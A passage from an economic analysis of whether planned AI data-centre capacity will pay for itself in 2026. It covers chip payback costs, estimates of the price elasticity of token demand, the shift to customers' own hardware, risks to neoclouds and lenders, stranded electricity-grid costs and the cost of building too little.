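- **Absorption (20%).** Token use keeps growing at least 2.5-fold a year, and every data centre earns its cost.
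- **Services (18%).** Models become interchangeable, and most of the profit goes to companies that choose between them and manage the work.
- **Political split (12%).** Export controls on AI models divide the market.

These percentages are judgements, not results calculated by the model. Over five rounds of revision, the probability of a crash rose from 15% to 30%, then fell to 25%. Comments from reviewers, including ChatGPT, led to the last change. The scenarios also overlap, since export controls could coincide with any of the others. The growth thresholds are more useful because anyone can recalculate them with different assumptions.

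### Full data centres can still lose money

Whether the chips pay for themselves depends on price as well as on how much of the time they are busy. On Matsuoka's figures, a GB300 bought in 2026 costs about 17 cents for each petabyte it fetches from memory, including the purchase price. If the chip is busy only 45% of the time, the cost rises to 37 cents.

Once the owner has paid for the chip, running it costs only about 2.5 cents per petabyte, so the owner loses less by renting it out at 5 cents than by switching it off. A surplus of chips could therefore push prices far below what new data centres need to pay for themselves, and the surplus wouldn't disappear quickly.

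An owner's risk depends on when they bought their chips. Matsuoka calculates what share of tokens must sell at premium prices for each year's purchases to break even, and considers 10–20% realistic. If premium prices hold, the required share is 31% for chips bought at the high prices of 2026, but 10–17% for those bought in 2028 and 2029. If premium prices fall along with those of cheap models and the memory shortage continues, the required share for 2028 and 2029 purchases is 21–38%. For chips bought in 2027, it is only 8–11% in every case he examined.

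Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, found that models priced at $5 or more per million input tokens handled only 3.3% of OpenRouter's traffic, while about 80% went to models under $1. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, so expensive models probably have a larger share among companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The evidence on whether premium prices are holding is mixed. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that 97% of the 732 price changes on OpenRouter in the 90 days to 19 November were for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only 6% of closed models changed price. But these figures count every change equally, and a few of the closed-model cuts were important. In September, OpenAI halved the prices of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic made large price cuts to Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, according to UA.News'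 *Spending on AI tokens rose only 1.5% in August–September*.

Gartner's estimate in dollars is more pessimistic than Matsuoka's. Gartner (2026) calculates that data centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. But it expects AI revenue from those data centres to reach at most $3.6 trillion, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026).

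Timing explains part of that gap. A chip installed in 2030 will earn most of its revenue after 2030, so a calculation that stops that year counts much of the cost and little of the income. Gartner says the industry might reach a 12% return by the end of 2032 at the earliest. That is a disappointing investment for a company with other profits, but a company that has to repay loans in 2029 could go bankrupt.

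Data centres can pay for themselves quickly if they are well used. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimated short payback periods at the prices and utilisation of the time. They named uncertain demand and the need to replace chips every few years as the main risks.

### Do cheaper tokens raise use enough?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find new uses for cheaper power. Investors often apply this "Jevons paradox" to AI. Fortune (2026) describes an economist who used it to explain why AI costs would keep rising, even though the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023.

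The dispute is about the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls 1%. At an elasticity of 1, halving the price doubles use and leaves spending unchanged. If the price halves because each token needs half as much computing, the amount of hardware in use doesn't change either.

Cheaper tokens help to fill data centres only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. If token prices and the data per token both fell 30% a year, and nothing else increased demand, an elasticity of 1 would leave 38% of capacity in use in 2029. Reaching 90% would require an elasticity of about 1.8.

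Most estimates of the price elasticity of demand for tokens are well below the level needed to fill the planned capacity. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* puts the short-run elasticity just above 1 and concludes that there is limited scope for a Jevons effect. whoisnnamdi, in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, found almost exactly 1. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives a higher figure, 1.42, but it comes from a simulation rather than measured demand. Even an elasticity of 1.42 would fill only about 60% of the capacity. The long-run elasticity may be higher than the short-run one, since companies need time to build products around cheaper tokens.

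Discounts on a single model make demand look more sensitive to price than it is. OpenAI cut the prices of two models for about three weeks in summer 2026, and their daily use on OpenRouter rose 5.6-fold and 13.8-fold. But most of the market share they gained came from other companies' models, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Data centre owners as a group gain nothing when a customer moves a job to another model that needs the same amount of computing.

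The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is more optimistic. Its *Jevons or Bust* reports that the price per token on OpenRouter fell to about a third of its February level while paid use grew fivefold. Spending therefore rose by about two thirds. The firm concedes that price and use moving in opposite directions doesn't prove that one caused the other.

Data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, suggest that the effect weakened after July. UA.News reports that spending on tokens by Ramp's customers rose 42% in July but only 1.5% across August and September. In Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026), Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said the Jevons paradox "broke" over two months, though he thought this might be temporary. One of his explanations was that many office jobs, such as accounting, may not need a cleverer model than companies already have.

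In October, spending was 1.65% higher than in September and the average price per token was down 21%, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). If both figures cover the same month, token use rose by about 29%, which implies an elasticity of 1.07. The word "Broke" in the title is therefore too strong, because use still grew quickly, though only about fast enough to offset the lower price.

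Over a longer period, token use has grown much too fast for lower prices alone to explain. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that token use among Ramp's customers grew 11.1-fold while their spending grew 4.7-fold. If price were the only cause, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.8. More likely, better models and coding agents gave companies reasons to use AI that they hadn't had before at any price.

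The timing of the price falls supports this. The data company YipitData estimated that effective token prices fell 39% between July and December 2025 but only 6% in early 2026. Yet agents overtook people on OpenRouter in February 2026, when prices were fairly stable.

Both sides can therefore be partly right. Dubach (2026), in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, argues that token volumes rise about as fast as prices fall, so cheaper tokens don't raise revenue on their own. This is consistent with the elasticity estimates, but it doesn't rule out rapid revenue growth from new kinds of work, which always-on agents are supposed to bring.

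Ramp's economists looked for signs of autonomous AI work at weekends. An agent that ran evenly all week would do about 14% of its work on Sundays. Sunday's share of businesses' token use fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. Ramp concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work.

This is good evidence about the agents of summer 2026 but weak evidence about always-on agents, because OpenAI launched dots a day before the quarter ended and Claude Duet came three weeks later. The weekend test would also miss many agents that respond to events, because business email and invoices mostly arrive on working days.

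Spending is also concentrated among very few customers. Glyman confirmed that the top 1% of businesses account for 80% of token spending. If they cut their spending by a tenth, the other 99% would have to spend 40% more to make up for it. UA.News reports that the top 1% spent nearly $10,000 per employee in the summer, compared with $12–15 a month at the median company. The median company could spend much more, but a car dealership may never need as many coding agents as a software company.

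### Work that moves to customers' own machines

The planned data centres could be short of customers even if total token use grows fast enough, because open-weight models allow a company to run AI on its own hardware, from a desktop machine to a room full of racks. Matsuoka therefore separates total use from metered use, which customers pay a provider for. Only metered use helps repay the cost of a cloud data centre.

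Suppose total use grows at Goldman's rate and customers run 5% of tokens on their own machines in 2026. If that share reaches 30% in 2029, metered use grows 2.0-fold a year, just above the 1.9-fold that the model requires. If it reaches 50%, metered use grows only 1.8-fold. A large move to owned hardware would therefore slow the growth of metered use, but only a very large one would turn Goldman's forecast into a glut by itself.

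Companies may move to local hardware more for privacy than to save money. Matsuoka expects companies in Japan and much of Europe to start directly with open models on local hardware, because they fear that American providers will exploit their data. For other companies, the saving depends on how heavily they use the machine. He cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical H100s ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending mainly on how heavily the chips were used. A machine used only in office hours may cost more than renting. Always-on agents could change that by using it at night.

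Chip makers lose much less than cloud providers do when companies move work from the cloud to their own hardware. Chip makers still sell the hardware, and may sell more of it, because separate companies can't share idle chips as a cloud provider's customers can.

### Who loses if agents come late

AI companies lose money first if agent use grows more slowly, because many have promised to pay for computing whether or not they use it. Anthropic had ample cash after its share sale. OpenAI was in a weaker position, with an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, counting pay in shares as an expense. It was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors, according to Freedom Bunker.

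A cloud provider is protected only while its customers can pay. Matsuoka describes how a shortfall could spread. If OpenAI couldn't meet its spending commitments, Oracle would lose much of the $523 billion of future business it has reported, but would still owe the debt it took on to build the data centres. Nvidia would then lose orders from Oracle and the value of its stakes in AI companies. Memory makers would be opening new factories just as orders fell.

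Commentators often put the total for this network of deals at over $800 billion, which includes both firm commitments and much weaker ones. For example, Nvidia signed only a letter of intent for its $100 billion investment in OpenAI, and the deal stalled in early 2026.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft can use income from their other businesses to cover AI losses for years, but the "neoclouds", smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, can't. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to lose their independence by 2030. CoreWeave, one of the largest, paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter of 2026, and the net debt of IREN, another neocloud, rose from $216 million to $4.43 billion, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*.

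Some chip rents were already falling by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) reports that SpaceX cut the rent for its Nvidia Blackwell chips by almost 30% as Anthropic returned chips. Parekh points out that American restrictions on Chinese companies also free up chips for others, so weak demand may not be the only cause.

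When a data centre loses value, its lenders lose money only after the owners' stake is wiped out. If a neocloud borrows $7 billion to build a $10 billion data centre and the data centre's value drops to $6 billion, the owners lose their whole $3 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion. AI chips are risky security for a loan because they lose value within a few years even when demand is strong. JPMorgan Chase estimated in 2025 that borrowing could finance up to $7 trillion of AI spending, according to ComSoc Techblog's *Gartner* (2025). In one deal, Meta paid about one percentage point more in interest to raise $27 billion through bonds that don't appear on its balance sheet.

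In autumn 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that several chip makers were each planning production on the assumption that OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others would buy huge volumes from them. If two makers expect the same $50 billion order, one will be left with chips or factories it doesn't need, even if agents arrive on time. Fakti.bg also cites an estimate that AI companies backed by Nvidia could provide about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in 2027.

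### Electricity customers

Households and ordinary businesses can lose money on data centres they have no connection with, because a utility usually recovers the cost of power plants and lines from its customers over decades. For example, a utility might spend $3 billion to serve a new data centre and plan to recover $100 million a year for 30 years, ignoring interest. If the data centre closes after ten years, the utility still has $2 billion to recover. Recovering it from a million other customers would cost each of them $100 a year for the next 20 years.

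A utility has to start building years before it knows whether agents will become widespread, and it may not know how many data centres to expect. Developers often ask several utilities for power before choosing one site, as Xie and colleagues explain. If three utilities each plan for the same 1-gigawatt data centre, the national forecast is 2 gigawatts too high. Similarly, less than a quarter of the wind, solar and storage projects in the queue for a grid connection have ended up operating.

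Utilities can shift much of this risk back to the data centre's owner. Xie and colleagues list deposits, minimum bills and separate rates for very large users as ways to do this. In Louisiana, Meta has agreed to cover the costs of three gas-fired units with about 2.26 gigawatts of capacity, plus up to 1.5 gigawatts of solar, for its Hyperion data centre. How well such a contract protects other customers depends on whether it lasts as long as the plants.

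If a data centre closes, a power plant built to supply it can serve new factories or electric cars, so growth in other demand for electricity would reduce the loss. A substation built for one remote campus is much harder to reuse. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, expects a glut large enough to damage the whole economy, but thinks regulators generally know how to keep stranded grid costs off household bills.

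### The cost of building too little

Companies that hold back to avoid these losses risk turning customers away. In mid-2026, Google's Sundar Pichai said the company was still short of supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it wouldn't meet all its demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027 either. Tunguz quotes both in *There's not enough AI* and points to rising prices for the newest top models. Both companies have a reason to exaggerate the shortage, since they sell computing and want investors to approve of their spending, but Anthropic's expensive rentals show that it was real.

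In Matsuoka's model, demand in 2029 is 43% above capacity with Goldman's growth rate and 30% yearly savings. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, prices would have to rise 43% to bring demand down to capacity, and owners of existing data centres would earn 43% more from the same chips. Customers would drop the jobs that were no longer worth the price. Agents that check for small tasks all day would probably be among the first they dropped.

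If too much capacity is built, owners and lenders lose money but users get cheap computing, much as the surplus fibre of the late 1990s remained available after its builders went bankrupt. A shortage raises prices for users and delays agents that would otherwise be worth running. An investor therefore has good reason to worry more about a glut, while a government that cares mainly about the benefits of AI might prefer some excess capacity, as long as taxpayers and electricity customers don't have to pay for it.

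A shortage of electricity is especially expensive because it can leave finished data centres idle. On McKinsey's figures, a gigawatt of AI capacity includes about $25 billion of chips and other computing hardware. If that equipment is written off over four years, it loses more than $6 billion of value each year it sits without power. This helps explain why the developers of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, obtained permits for about 360 megawatts of their own gas turbines as well as a grid connection.
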